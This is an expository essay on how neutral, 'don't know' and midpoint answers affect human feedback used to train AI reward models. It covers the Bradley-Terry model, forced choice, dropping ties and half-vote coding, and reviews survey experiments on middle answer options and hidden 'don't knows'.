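# What a neutral or indifferent option does to human moral and preference feedback

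## What a neutral answer can mean, and how a reward model reads a choice

A neutral option is any answer that takes no side, such as "neither agree nor disagree" in the middle of a scale, "equal", "pass", "flip a coin" or "don't know". Survey researchers disagree about whether to offer one. People who train AI systems on human judgments now face the same decision, since much of that training involves asking someone which of two outputs is better. Whoever designs the comparison must decide whether to allow a neutral answer and, if so, how to count it. This is difficult because a neutral answer doesn't show why the person chose it.

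Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her mother has dementia, that she once promised never to put her in a care home, and that looking after her has become unbearable. She asks whether it would be wrong to break the promise. In reply A, the chatbot says that it would not be wrong and that such promises have limits. In reply B, it says that the promise still binds her and that she should first try paid help at home. Annotators, who judge outputs for AI developers, see both replies and can press "A is better", "B is better" or "neutral", and six of them press "neutral".

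### Six people, one button

One annotator thinks the two replies are equally good. This is indifference in the strict sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines as "equal in value to". If either reply were improved slightly, say by adding the number of a respite-care service, this annotator would pick the improved one.

Another annotator would still be undecided with the extra phone number. She finds reply A humane but also shockingly quick with a promise made to a parent, and she has the same divided response to reply B. She is ambivalent, meaning that she has strong reasons or feelings on both sides at once. A scale from bad to good cannot show this. In a pilot study reported in *Let's not be indifferent about robots*, Stapels and Eyssel (2021) asked 39 people to rate words from 1 (negative) to 7 (positive). "Robot" averaged 4.03 and "stapler" 4.10,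 although people have hopes and fears about a robot in the home and hardly any feelings about a stapler. *Beyond the bipolar* also describes respondents who chose a middle answer and then reported mixed feelings.

An ambivalent person may still be able to rank the two options when pressed. Incomparability is the further case in which she cannot rank them even after one gets slightly better. The usual example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* takes from Joseph Raz, is a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist: neither seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still does not seem better than the musical one. (Some philosophers put such cases down to vagueness or to missing knowledge.)

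The next annotator is nineteen, has never thought about what grown children owe their parents, and has no opinion. Political scientists call an answer given without an underlying opinion a non-attitude. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for non-attitudes in ratings of chatbot replies. One person had judged the same exchange, "Hello" followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", on three occasions and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers picked out 44 such cases, in which the scores had moved by at least 15 points, and classed 25 as non-attitudes. Because they selected cases with shifting scores, this share can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

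An annotator who chooses "neutral" to save effort looks much the same from outside as one who has no opinion, but the two are separate problems. The first annotator could form a view, but he is forty pairs into a shift and "neutral" requires no reading. Survey researchers call this satisficing, which means giving an acceptable answer with little effort instead of working out one's best answer. *Support for authoritarianism and use of force*, a national survey in the United States in mid-2025, left neutral midpoints out of its answer scales because of this concern, while acknowledging that the literature is divided. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistent ratings persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, which suggests that low effort is not the whole explanation.

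The fifth annotator has read both replies carefully and leans towards B, but he presses "neutral" because he does not want a machine's moral advice to depend on him. It is well documented outside AI that people sometimes refuse to decide. In the experiments in *Not taking responsibility* (2017), participants asked to choose which of two equally deserving people should receive a reward preferred to throw it away. Mancini (2013), in *Moral choices*, studied a version of the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Participants who chose to do nothing said they did not want to interfere with the "natural order", a motive Mancini calls the "Do not play God" principle.

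The sixth annotator would herself have taken reply A's advice. But families and religions differ over what children owe their parents, and she thinks a chatbot with a very large audience should treat both views equally. Her neutral answer is a judgment about how to treat the two replies, and it leaves open how good either of them is. She would object to anyone choosing between them, whereas an annotator who merely refuses to decide would be content for someone else to choose. The same principle of equal treatment applies when the alternatives are people. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) note in *Indecision Modeling* that many philosophers accept a coin flip as a way to decide when the claims on either side are, or appear, equal.

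The label "neutral" also doesn't distinguish between these people. Two mathematics teachers in *Q methodology as an integrative approach* met a neutral category while sorting statements about their work. One had missed having that option in an earlier questionnaire and connected it with feeling undecided. The other took "neutral" to mean having no opinion, and she had an opinion on every statement. More specific labels are possible. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) used several for a choice between two patients, including "Both patients are too similar", "Neither patient deserves the kidney" and "I need more information", but tested them on language models, not people.

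### From choices to scores

A reward model is a neural network that stands in for annotators by giving each AI output a single number, its score. Developers build and use it in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes two replies to the same prompt, an annotator picks one, and the developer stores the prompt with the chosen and rejected replies. The developer then uses many such records to adjust the network until the chosen replies tend to score higher than the rejected ones. Next, the language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser shifts the language model towards replies that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Annotators are no longer involved at this stage, and the scores already reflect whatever the developer took "neutral" to mean.

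In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) extended the method to complex tasks. Their contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, spending three to five seconds on the average pair. Developers have since added training signals that need no human opinion, such as answers that a computer can check, but Ghafouri and colleagues still count preference-based supervision as central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. Pairs remain the common format because, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they are simple and "map naturally to probabilistic choice models".

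The choice model in question is nearly always the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one item. If reply A has score rA and reply B has score rB, then

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose A scores 2.5 and B scores 1.5, a reward gap of 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the probability that an annotator picks A is 1/1.37, or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 0 gives 50%. Scores of 102.5 and 101.5 would also give 73%, because "only the reward difference matters" (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). So the network cannot learn from a comparison that both replies are excellent or that both are terrible.

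Swapping A and B in the formula gives B a probability of 27%. The two probabilities add up to 100% at every gap, which leaves no probability for "neutral". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as the model's first limitation that it cannot represent "equally good" and forces a strict preference. The 50% at a gap of zero is the probability that someone who must choose will choose A, not the probability that they would call it a tie. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, but those random answers also go to one clip or the other.

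A deeper assumption sits in the scores themselves. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. By giving every reply a number, the developer therefore takes for granted what preference theorists call completeness: a person always prefers one item or is indifferent between them. The annotator who cannot rank the replies has no counterpart in the model. (Statisticians have versions of the formula that give ties a probability of their own, but the standard one does not.)

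### Three ways of handling a neutral answer

Given a formula with two outcomes and people with more than two responses, developers have three usual ways out.

A forced-choice question requires annotators to pick a side. Its designer assumes that a person who would have pressed "neutral" either has a slight lean worth recording or has none and will pick at random, so that the picks cancel out over many annotators. Most preference datasets for language models work this way, according to *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024). The paper gives an example from a widely used dataset released by the AI company Anthropic, in which a user wants to buy a suit and does not know where to begin. One reply asks about the price range and the other asks about measurements. The dataset lists the price question as chosen and the measurements question as rejected, yet the average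 gap between the two replies' scores was 0.00019 across ten reward models that other researchers had trained on the data.

Dropping means offering the neutral answer and then deleting it before the analysis. This assumes that the answer carries no information about which item is better, and that the people who gave it would have divided in the same proportions as everybody else. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, drops ties when comparing two AI models, arguing that a tie favours neither model. This is reasonable for Lee's aim of finding out which model people prefer. In reward-model training, dropping a neutral answer can also remove the whole pair from the data, if that answer was the pair's only judgment.

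Half-vote coding keeps the answer and counts it as half a vote for each side. This treats the person as indifferent, so the two scores should be equal. After each judgment, training changes the reward gap in proportion to the recorded label (1 for A, 0 for B, 0.5 for neutral) minus the predicted probability of A. For the pair with a gap of 1, the predicted probability is 0.73. The difference is 0.27 for a vote for A, which widens the gap, and -0.73 for a vote for B, which narrows it. For a half-vote it is -0.23, and half-votes keep narrowing the gap until it reaches zero. A dropped answer doesn't change the gap.

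Christiano and colleagues used two of these methods side by side. Their contractors could mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or say that they could not compare them, which kept the pair out of the database. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) follows the same convention with simulated annotators, discarding a pair when neither clip is informative and assigning 0.5 when the two are nearly indistinguishable. The programmer of a simulation defines what "equal" means, but a developer who collects answers from people has to guess what they meant by it.

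McElfresh and colleagues illustrate the guesses with a hypothetical vote. Sixteen people must choose between X and Y, and X wins by 10 to 6. When the same sixteen vote again with a neutral option, 4 choose X, 5 choose Y and 7 choose neutral. The last column below adds the reward gap that the Bradley-Terry formula would fit to each count.

| Method | Votes for X | Votes for Y | Share for X | Fitted gap (X minus Y) |
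|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 10 | 6 | 62.5% | +0.51 |
| Dropping | 4 | 5 | 44.4% | −0.22 |
| Half-vote coding | 7.5 | 8.5 | 46.9% | −0.13 |

The winner changes with the method. If the nine people who took a side in the second vote had voted the same way in the first, the seven neutral voters must have split 6 to 1 for X when they had to choose. Dropping the neutral answers treats those seven as if they would have split about 3 to 4, like the other nine, and half-vote coding splits them evenly. McElfresh and colleagues point out that these are factual claims about people, which can be tested by giving one group the neutral option, withholding it from another, and checking whether the proportions match.

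Forced choice and half-vote coding agree if everyone who sees a tie picks at random when forced to choose, which is the exact condition Liu and colleagues state. The share choosing A then equals the share who truly prefer A plus half the share who see a tie, which is the half-vote count. The condition fails when people without a preference fall back on a habit, such as choosing the reply on the left.

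Treating "equal" as "same score" raises an old puzzle even when people are sincerely indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences illustrates it with a thousand cups of coffee. The first has no sugar, and each later cup has one grain more than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so an honest taster answers "equal" 999 times. If each of those answers meant equal scores, the unsweetened cup would have the same score as the last cup, which is noticeably sweeter.

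Half-votes also make shared indifference indistinguishable from disagreement. Ten annotators who all find the replies about the mother equally good contribute the same amount to the training objective as ten who split five to five, and both groups pull the reward gap to zero. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for keeping the two cases separate, because the split reflects a disagreement about values and the ties do not.

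## Survey experiments that offer or withhold a middle or "don't know" answer

Dropping neutral answers and counting them as half-votes both depend on a guess about how people would have voted without a neutral option. Survey researchers have been testing such guesses since the 1940s with split-ballot experiments. A pollster randomly divides a sample in half and asks both halves the same question, but offers one half an extra answer, such as "keep things as they are now". Because the split is random, a difference between the halves that is too big to be luck must come from the extra answer.

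A split ballot cannot show which version of an opinion question is better. Kalton and Schuman (1982) explain why in their review, *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*. Researchers can in principle check an answer about hourly pay against the true figure, but opinions have no such outside record. A split ballot therefore tests whether two versions of an opinion question give consistent results, and when they don't, researchers learn only that the answers are sensitive to the form of the question.

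### How much the middle grows

Schuman and Presser published the best-known early experiments in a 1981 book. They asked Americans whether they were liberal or conservative, whether marijuana laws should become stricter or less strict, and whether the United States gave too much or too little foreign aid. Half the respondents also heard a middle answer ("middle of the road", "the same as now" or "the right amount"). For the other half, interviewers recorded a middle answer only if someone volunteered it. According to Kalton and Schuman, offering the middle answer raised the share of respondents who chose it by 10 to 20 percentage points in this series.

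Kalton, Roberts and Holt (1980) found larger increases, from 15 to 49 points, in the six tests they reported in *The Effects of Offering a Middle Response Option with Opinion Questions*. They also looked for social groups that were especially drawn to the middle option and found few significant differences. Some of the increase in middle answers in these early studies came from people who would otherwise have said "don't know". Rugg and Cantril found in 1944 that fewer people gave that answer when offered a midpoint, and later experimenters found the same, but the effect was small. In Schuman and Presser's data, it averaged 2 points and was not statistically significant.

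The position of the middle answer matters too, at least when the question is read aloud. In 1987 Bishop published experiments on nuclear power in which respondents could favour building more plants, closing all of them, or operating only those already built. More people chose to keep the existing plants when that answer came last than when it came second. Bishop, Hippler and colleagues put the question to students in Cincinnati and Mannheim, some by telephone and some on paper (*A comparison of response effects in self-administered and telephone surveys*, 1987). By telephone, moving the middle answer to the end raised its share in both countries, though the 15-point rise in Mannheim fell just short of statistical significance in a small sample. On paper, where students could see all three answers at once, the order made no significant difference. A question about divorce law showed no order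 effect in either format, although Schuman and Presser had found one with the general public.

People with a settled wish to keep the existing plants running would presumably choose that answer wherever it came in the list. Some telephone respondents must have had weaker views, since their choice depended on which answer they heard last.

### Whether the two sides keep their balance

A middle option can draw more people to the middle without changing which side is ahead. In Schuman and Presser's experiments, the additional middle answers came from both sides in proportion to their size, so the ratio of supporters to opponents stayed the same. Dropping neutral answers does no harm when this ratio is unchanged. Ayidiya and McClendon repeated the experiments by mail in 1990 and got similar results.

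Kalton and Schuman call the finding "comforting", but report that it failed in two of the three tests by Kalton and colleagues that used a three-point scale. Bishop's experiments also went against it. *Middle alternatives revisited*, a later paper on British survey data, describes the shifts in these two sets of studies as neither substantial nor consistent in direction. Because the direction varies, a pollster can't correct for a missing middle option by, for example, always subtracting a few points from the "yes" side. She would have to run a split ballot on her own question to measure the shift.

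Many analysts try to avoid the difficulty by comparing groups, such as graduates and non-graduates, instead of using the totals. They assume that any effect of the wording is the same in both groups and cancels out. Kalton and Schuman found little evidence that a middle answer distorts such comparisons, but they advised against relying on the assumption uncritically because the wording changes the totals so much.

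### One table, two explanations

Even a large and well-run split ballot leaves open why the middle grew. Suppose that a pollster asks 100 people each version of the marijuana question and gets these (invented) results:

| Version | Stricter | Less strict | Same as now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle withheld | 60 | 40 | not offered |
| Middle offered | 45 | 30 | 25 |

The 25 people in every hundred who chose the middle may really want the laws left alone. If so, the second row is accurate, and withholding the middle pushed 15 of them into favouring stricter laws and 10 into favouring looser ones, answers they did not believe. Or everybody may have a view, and 15 people who mildly favour stricter laws and 10 who mildly favour looser ones took the middle because it was easier. If so, the first row is accurate. Any mixture of the two would produce the same table. *Middle alternatives revisited*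 makes this criticism of the whole early literature, and calls the first error "forced directional" responding and the second satisficing.

The balance between the sides does not distinguish the two explanations. In the invented table, it is 60 to 40 in both rows under either one. When the balance does shift, the cause could be leaning people who come mostly from one side, or neutral people who don't choose at random when pressed. For example, many respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, a habit called acquiescence. A neutral person with this habit ends up on the "agree" side whenever the middle is missing. Kalton and Schuman cite an experiment in which 59.6% agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. When other respondents heard the reverse statement, that social conditions are more to blame, only 43.2% disagreed.

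Even asking the same people both versions would not show whether those who choose the neutral option have a leaning, because a forced answer looks the same in the data whether it reflects a leaning or a guess. Researchers have therefore examined who chooses the neutral option, under what conditions, and whether the remaining answers get better or worse when it is offered.

### Satisficing

In 1991, the psychologist and survey researcher Jon Krosnick proposed the main theory of who chooses a middle or "don't know" answer. Answering an opinion question properly means understanding it, searching memory for what bears on it, combining the results into a judgment, and matching that judgment to one of the answers offered. This takes effort, and respondents gain little from doing it well. Krosnick argued that many people satisfice instead, settling for an answer that seems good enough.

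How likely a respondent is to satisfice depends on the difficulty of the question, her ability and her motivation. A question about the estate tax, for example, is harder than one about the minimum wage. Ability means roughly how practised she is at the kind of thinking the question requires, and researchers often use schooling as a stand-in for it. Motivation falls when the topic bores her or the interview drags on. Satisficing should be most common when a tired person with little schooling is asked a hard question. A neutral option makes satisficing easy, because "neither" or "no opinion" is an acceptable answer that takes no thought.

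It follows that a designer who removes the option should get more real opinions, because people who have one will now do the work of reporting it. If these people think much like everyone else, the balance between the sides should also stay put, as Schuman and Presser found. (That last condition is an extra assumption. People with less schooling might well hold different views on taxes.)

In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002), Krosnick and colleagues used nine experiments from three household surveys to test whether satisficing explains "no opinion" answers. The older view among survey researchers was that offering this option spares people who have no opinion from having to invent one. In the experiments, the option appealed most to respondents with the least education and to those who answered secretly. Both results fit satisficing. For example, people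 have less reason to make an effort when nobody will hear their answer. But the education result fits the older view almost as well, because people with less schooling may also be more likely to have no opinion on a policy.

The evidence on answer quality matters more. If offering "don't know" had mainly removed people without opinions, the remaining answers should have been better, but they were not. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) review this debate in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*. They write that the profession concluded it was better to leave the option out, because it shrinks the usable sample without any benefit. Many survey organisations now omit it. The General Social Survey, a long-running American study, offers no "don't know" on self-completed attitude questions, but lets people skip them.

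However, there was already evidence that some people without an opinion will give one when a question doesn't offer "no opinion" as an answer. In two experiments that Kalton and Schuman describe, Schuman and Presser asked about proposed laws so obscure that hardly anyone could have heard of them, and 30% of respondents gave an opinion anyway. When "no opinion" was explicitly offered, 10% or fewer did. Bishop and colleagues got similar results with an issue they had made up, where satisficing could not have hidden true opinions because there were none. On ordinary topics, opening with "Do you have an opinion on this?" typically raised the share of "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 percentage points. Yet once the researchers set those answers aside, the balance of opinion was mostly the same with and without the opening question.

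### Does a middle answer make the data worse?

Two papers that Krosnick himself co-wrote suggest that removing the midpoint does not improve the data. We would expect an improvement if satisficing were the main reason respondents chose it.

In *Middle Alternatives, Acquiescence, and the Quality of Questionnaire Data*, O'Muircheartaigh, Krosnick and Helic (2000) used an experiment from the 1992 Eurobarometer, a survey of public opinion in European countries. Respondents agreed or disagreed with several statements about science and technology, with or without a middle answer. When several statements measure the same attitude, a statistical model can separate what a person's answers have in common from the random noise in each one. Answers had less noise when the middle was available, which made them more reliable, but their validity, meaning how well they measured the intended attitude, did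 not change. The extra noise without a middle is what one would expect if neutral people who can't give a neutral answer pick a side more or less at random. The paper recommends offering the middle.

In 2019 Wang and Krosnick compared question types across six telephone surveys. Leaving out the middle answer lowered data quality for questions that presented two conditions and offered "about equally" as the middle, and for rating questions with "fair" in the middle. It never helped for unipolar questions, which run from none of something to a great deal of it. The surveys supported the suspicion that people who choose a middle answer actually lean one way only for questions whose middle was "neither good nor bad", where asking those people which way they leaned, if at all, brought a marginally significant improvement. The "about equally" result matters most for AI annotation, because someone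 who compares two chatbot replies is also weighing two things against each other.

Studies of reliability have reached different results. *Middle alternatives revisited* summarises work by Alwin, who compared scales of different lengths over a large pool of questions and found that three-point scales were significantly less reliable than two-point ones. He attributed this to uncertainty about what the midpoint means. Five-point scales were about as reliable as four-point ones, so in these comparisons scales with a middle option were less reliable only when they had three answers. A comparison with the buttons "A", "B" and "neutral" also has three answers. However, the Eurobarometer experiment is the better guide to the effect of adding a middle option, because it varied the answers to the same questions, while Alwin compared different questions.

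The label on the middle option also affects what choosing it means. In the classic experiments, the middle answers were substantive positions, such as keeping the marijuana laws as they are, which a person can hold firmly. "Neither agree nor disagree" is now far more common, and it is also literally true of someone who has never thought about the matter. *Middle alternatives revisited* warns that results from the older type of midpoint may not apply to the newer one.

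### "Don't know" on a screen

Krosnick and colleagues drew their conclusions from face-to-face and telephone interviews held around 1990. In an interview, a respondent can say "I don't know" even if the question does not offer that answer, and the interviewer writes it down. Most polling has since moved online, where no interviewer is present to record such an answer.

Elkjær and Wlezien tested the effect of offering a "don't know" answer in an experiment with 4,810 American adults. Everyone answered "support" or "oppose" to eight policy questions, on subjects such as abortion, the minimum wage and the estate tax, and could skip any question. Half were also offered "don't know", and 15% of their responses were either that or a skip. In the other half, only 10 of 19,240 responses (0.05%) were skips, so letting people skip a question does not substitute for offering an explicit "don't know"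 answer. One participant answered "don't know" about the estate tax, later got the same question without that option, and wrote to the researchers that the second reply was "forced and therefore invalid".

The experiment also set two predictions against each other. If satisficers are hiding real opinions, then forcing them to answer should leave the balance between the sides alone. If people without opinions are guessing, their votes should split evenly and pull the result towards 50–50. Say that 75 people in a hundred have an opinion on a bill and 60 of them support it, which is 80%. Should the other 25 have to answer and guess, support falls to 72.5%. (Dropping neutral answers relies on the first prediction, half-vote coding on the second.)

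Results from the whole sample gave little support to the guessing theory. Offering "don't know" moved the balance of answers away from 50–50 by about 1 point on average, which could be due to chance. The largest shift was 3 points, on Covid vaccine mandates.

Results were different among the 18% of participants who had answered at most one of five factual questions about politics correctly. They divided almost evenly on the estate tax when they could not say "don't know", but when they could, only 39% of those who took a side wanted to keep the tax, a difference of 10 points. Their balance of opinion also moved in the predicted direction by 7.2 points on abortion and 5.6 on an infrastructure bill. Among the best-informed participants, it hardly moved on these three questions. On three other questions, including vaccine mandates, the prediction also failed for the less informed group. Elkjær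 and Wlezien suggest that people satisficed or used a rule of thumb on those questions instead of guessing. Testing eight questions at three levels of knowledge gave many opportunities for a chance result, but it is plausible that guessing is concentrated among people who know little and is hard to see in the results for all participants.

Offering a "don't know" option can change a survey's conclusions. On abortion and infrastructure, it reversed which group was more supportive, the well informed or the poorly informed. Most participants wanted to abolish the estate tax when the option was absent, but when it was offered, "don't know" was the most popular answer, at 38.5%.

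Elkjær and Wlezien also found that people who saw a "don't know" option and didn't use it were more confident in their answers than people who weren't offered one, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax. They take this as evidence that the option helps to reveal true preferences. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because average confidence rises whenever the least certain people leave the group, whether they had a faint opinion or none.

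Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, got similar results with online panels in the United States and Australia. When Americans could not say that they had never heard of Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, 34% expressed some confidence in him and 42% not too much. Once Pew offered "Never heard of this person", these figures fell to 20% and 25%, a combined drop of 31 points. The shares with a lot of confidence or none at all barely changed. It seems that people who did not know who Modi was had been giving mild answers. They had split between the two mild answers in nearly the same proportions as the people who still chose them, so the new option hardly changed the balance between the two. Pew now leans towards offering "don't know" in the online part of its international surveys, because it lets people state their views more precisely.

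Prompting people who skip a question may be a middle course between offering and withholding a "don't know" option. *The effects of interactive requests on the quantity and quality of survey responses* cites a Dutch survey by de Leeuw, Hox and Boevé in which such a follow-up prompt, similar to what an interviewer does after a silence, raised response rates, especially in versions without an explicit "I don't know". But the extra answers are an improvement only if the people who gave them have opinions, which a response rate cannot show.

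Pew also asked its Australian respondents to rate Chinese universities on a five-point scale from best to worst. The share choosing the midpoint, "Average", fell from 47% to 33% when Pew added "Not sure". An online survey at an Austrian university asked 1,282 students about student participation in university affairs, randomly assigning them to scales with a midpoint, a "don't know", both or neither. Adding "don't know" to a scale with a midpoint cut the share of midpoint answers by 7 to 17 percentage points, while adding a midpoint to a scale with "don't know" cut the share of "don't know" answers by only 1 to 3. Adding "don't know" reduced midpoint answers far more among students who had not voted in the student union election than among those who had, which suggests that many non-voters had been choosing the midpoint to say they didn't know.

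## A British survey that asked people why they chose "neither"

The evidence about the Austrian non-voters is indirect, because it comes from comparing groups of students who saw different scales. In the British survey that Patrick Sturgis, Caroline Roberts and Patten Smith used for *Middle alternatives revisited*, an interviewer simply asked people why whenever they answered "neither". The researchers suspected that many of these people had no opinion and did not want to admit it, and they call such an answer a hidden "don't know".

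### What people meant by "neither"

In April and May 2008, the polling company Ipsos MORI interviewed 3,113 people across Britain face to face. Interviewers asked each person one of three questions, chosen at random: how satisfied they were with the performance of the European Commission, the EU's executive; how important it was for Britain to be at the forefront of nanotechnology; or whether the advantages of genetically modified (GM) foods outweigh any dangers. A printed card listed five answers, with a "neither" in the middle. The card left out "don't know", but interviewers recorded that answer when someone volunteered it.

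People who chose "neither" then got a follow-up question. They could say that they didn't really have an opinion, that they had "an opinion which is right in the middle", or that neither description fitted. In the last case, the interviewer wrote down the respondent's own explanation.

Few people said they had a middle opinion, and more than half said outright that they had no opinion. Most of those who explained their choice in their own words also had no opinion, since they said they didn't know or lacked information. The last column of the table includes them.

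| Question | Chose "neither" | Of these, claimed a middle opinion | Of these, hidden don't knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 312 of 1,029 (30%) | 16% | 79% |
| Nanotechnology | 125 of 1,031 (12%) | 13% | 84% |
| GM foods | 289 of 1,053 (27%) | 25% | 69% |

Some of the coding is debatable. Three people said the Commission "does not have Britain's interests at heart", and the coders classed their answers as neutral, although this sounds like a complaint. But there were too few such cases to change the result.

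When asked about the Commission, 29% of respondents said "don't know". Including those who chose "neither" but meant "don't know", 52% had no opinion, and only about 5% had a neutral one.

### Saving face

Sturgis and colleagues think people who choose "neither" when they have no opinion do so to avoid embarrassment, because "neither" looks like a considered position. If this explanation is right, they should most often be people who feel they ought to have an opinion. The researchers therefore compared them with people who openly said "don't know". On the Commission, 46% of the first group were fairly or very interested in politics, against 30% of the second. On GM foods, the figures for interest in science were 36% and 24%. The difference on nanotechnology went the same way but could be due to chance.

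A 2010 version of *Middle alternatives revisited* reports a similar pattern for education. Among people with no opinion, the odds of choosing "neither" rather than openly saying "don't know" were two to three times as high for graduates as for people without qualifications.

These results count against the idea that people choose "neither" only to save effort, since that should be most common among people with little interest or schooling. Low effort may still explain some of the answers. Someone who said "neither" to finish the interview sooner could say "no opinion" to the follow-up for the same reason, especially as that option came first on the list.

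If people chose "neither" to hide that they didn't know, it is also odd that they admitted it to the interviewer moments later. The follow-up may have made this easier by presenting "don't know" as an ordinary answer. Or perhaps they weren't hiding anything and just chose the closest answer on a card that did not list "don't know". Interested people might be especially careful to choose one of the listed answers.

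Sturgis and colleagues tested this possibility in October 2008 with 2,084 new respondents, half of whom saw "don't know" on the card. The option made almost no difference to how many people chose "neither". On the Commission, 24.7% chose it without the "don't know" option and 23.9% with it. On GM foods, the shares were 27.6% and 25.0%. Explicit "don't know" answers on the Commission rose from 24% to 31%, but the increase came from people who would otherwise have said they were satisfied or dissatisfied.

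In the online surveys by Pew and the Austrian university, by contrast, adding "don't know" or "not sure" drew many people away from the midpoint. This fits the face-saving explanation, because someone at a screen can click "not sure" without admitting anything to another person. But the online surveys also differed in their topics and scales, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an interviewer's presence.

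### Do people at the midpoint belong there?

A few years earlier, the American researchers Malhotra, Krosnick and Thomas had reached a more reassuring conclusion about people who choose the midpoint, in *Optimal Design of Branching Questions to Measure Bipolar Constructs* (2009). They studied questions that split a judgment into two steps. Respondents first said whether they approved of President Bush's performance, disapproved, or did neither. Those who took a side then said how strongly they felt, and those in the middle said whether they leaned one way.

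Malhotra and colleagues tested whether many people choose the midpoint because they can't be bothered to report a leaning. If so, asking them which way they lean and moving them to that side should make the answers better at predicting related opinions, such as how many billions of dollars the government should have spent on the military. In four national surveys, the leaning question never improved the predictions, and in one it made them significantly worse. The researchers concluded that "respondents who placed themselves at the midpoint belonged there". Asking people on either side how strongly they felt did improve the predictions.

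Both findings can be true, because the two surveys used different follow-up questions. In the American one, people could say that they leaned towards approving, leaned towards disapproving, or did not lean. This could reveal a hidden leaning, but someone who had never thought about the question could truthfully say that she did not lean, and she was then grouped with people who had weighed both sides. The American survey's topics were also more familiar. Most Americans in 2006 had some opinion of their president, while many Britons in 2008 had no opinion of the European Commission.

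The British result may help explain the American one, because some people without an opinion will guess when asked which way they lean.

A leaning question is still useful when people have a preference but reject its label. Malhotra and colleagues mention Americans who call themselves independents but, when asked, say they are closer to one party. Earlier research found that these people vote almost exactly like weak supporters of that party.

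### Wolves, unemployment benefits and personality

The British survey cannot show how common hidden don't knows are in general. Sturgis and colleagues chose subjects that few people had views on so that they would have enough hidden don't knows to study, and they expect lower shares on familiar issues. But pollsters also ask about obscure subjects. When the British Social Attitudes survey included the GM question in 2003, 37% of respondents answered "neither".

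In a Swedish experiment reported in *Reasons for Choosing the Midpoint in Response Scales* (2019), Lindgren, Lundmark and Martinsson asked 9,056 members of an online panel to rate two proposals, one to increase the number of wolves in Sweden and one to raise unemployment benefits. People who chose the midpoint explained why in their own words. The researchers accepted two kinds of reason as a true middle position: seeing points on both sides, and wanting to keep things as they are.

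On wolves, 61% of the explanations contained only other reasons, such as not knowing enough or finding the issue unimportant. In another group that could also choose "don't know", the midpoint's share of all answers was about 28%, compared with 41% without that option, but 54% of the explanations still contained only other reasons. Unemployment benefits are better known, and only 5% of people chose "don't know" when it was offered. Even so, just 35% of the people who chose the midpoint gave only accepted reasons, or 46% when "don't know" was available.

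The problem also occurs with familiar subjects. It occurs outside interviews too, so embarrassment in front of an interviewer cannot be the whole explanation. Some people presumably chose "neither good nor bad" because it seemed to fit.

In 2019, Lindgren and colleagues repeated the experiment and asked people to explain every answer, not only the midpoint. In their preliminary results on wolves, 48% of people at the midpoint mentioned a lack of knowledge, compared with 4% or fewer at each of the other four answers. People who know little seem to choose the midpoint when there is one, instead of spreading out over the scale.

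A person who chooses the midpoint may also be objecting to the question. In *'Neither agree, nor disagree'*, Baka, Figgou and Triga (2012) asked 71 users of a Greek website that matches voters with candidates to justify their middle answers. Some lacked knowledge and some felt torn. Others rejected the assumptions behind a statement, so treating their answers as halfway between agreeing and disagreeing would misrepresent them.

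The midpoint works better when people know the subject well, and most people know a good deal about themselves. Kankaraš and Capecchi (2024), in *Neither agree nor disagree*, analysed twelve personality scales from an online pilot study for the OECD. On all twelve, the people most likely to choose the midpoint had trait levels between those typical of people who agreed and people who disagreed, as we would expect if most of them really were in the middle. The scales were also slightly more reliable with a midpoint than without one.

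The exceptions were scales on honesty and on how people treat others, where neutral answers carried less information about the trait. Kankaraš and Capecchi suggest that some people used the midpoint to avoid an embarrassing question. That would also be face-saving, but these people presumably knew the true answer, such as whether they steal.

In another part of the study, 1,606 Americans answered the same statements with and without a midpoint. More than 90% of the people who had chosen the midpoint moved to a mild "agree" or "disagree" when it was missing. Kankaraš and Capecchi take this as a sign that they had used it properly, but it is weak evidence, since people who are guessing may also prefer a mild answer. How these people divided is more informative. On scales where most respondents agreed with the statements, the neutral ones also tended to agree when they had to choose. Half-vote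 coding, which assumes an even split, would have been wrong about them. (A habit of agreeing with statements could produce the same pattern.)

### When "no opinion" counts as halfway

Analysts usually number the answers on a five-point scale from 1 to 5, so "neither" counts as a 3. This is reasonable for someone whose opinion lies halfway between the two sides, but someone with no opinion doesn't belong anywhere on the scale. If one group has more people with no opinion than another, comparisons between the groups can be badly misleading.

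Suppose a pollster in a country applying to join the EU asks 100 men and 100 women about membership. She scores support as 1, the midpoint as 0 and opposition as -1. Suppose also that everyone who chooses the midpoint has no opinion.

| | Support | Midpoint | Oppose | Average score | Support among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 70 | 10 | 20 | 0.50 | 78% |
| Women | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0.40 | 83% |

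The women who have an opinion are more favourable to membership than the men. The average score makes women look less favourable only because more of them have no opinion.

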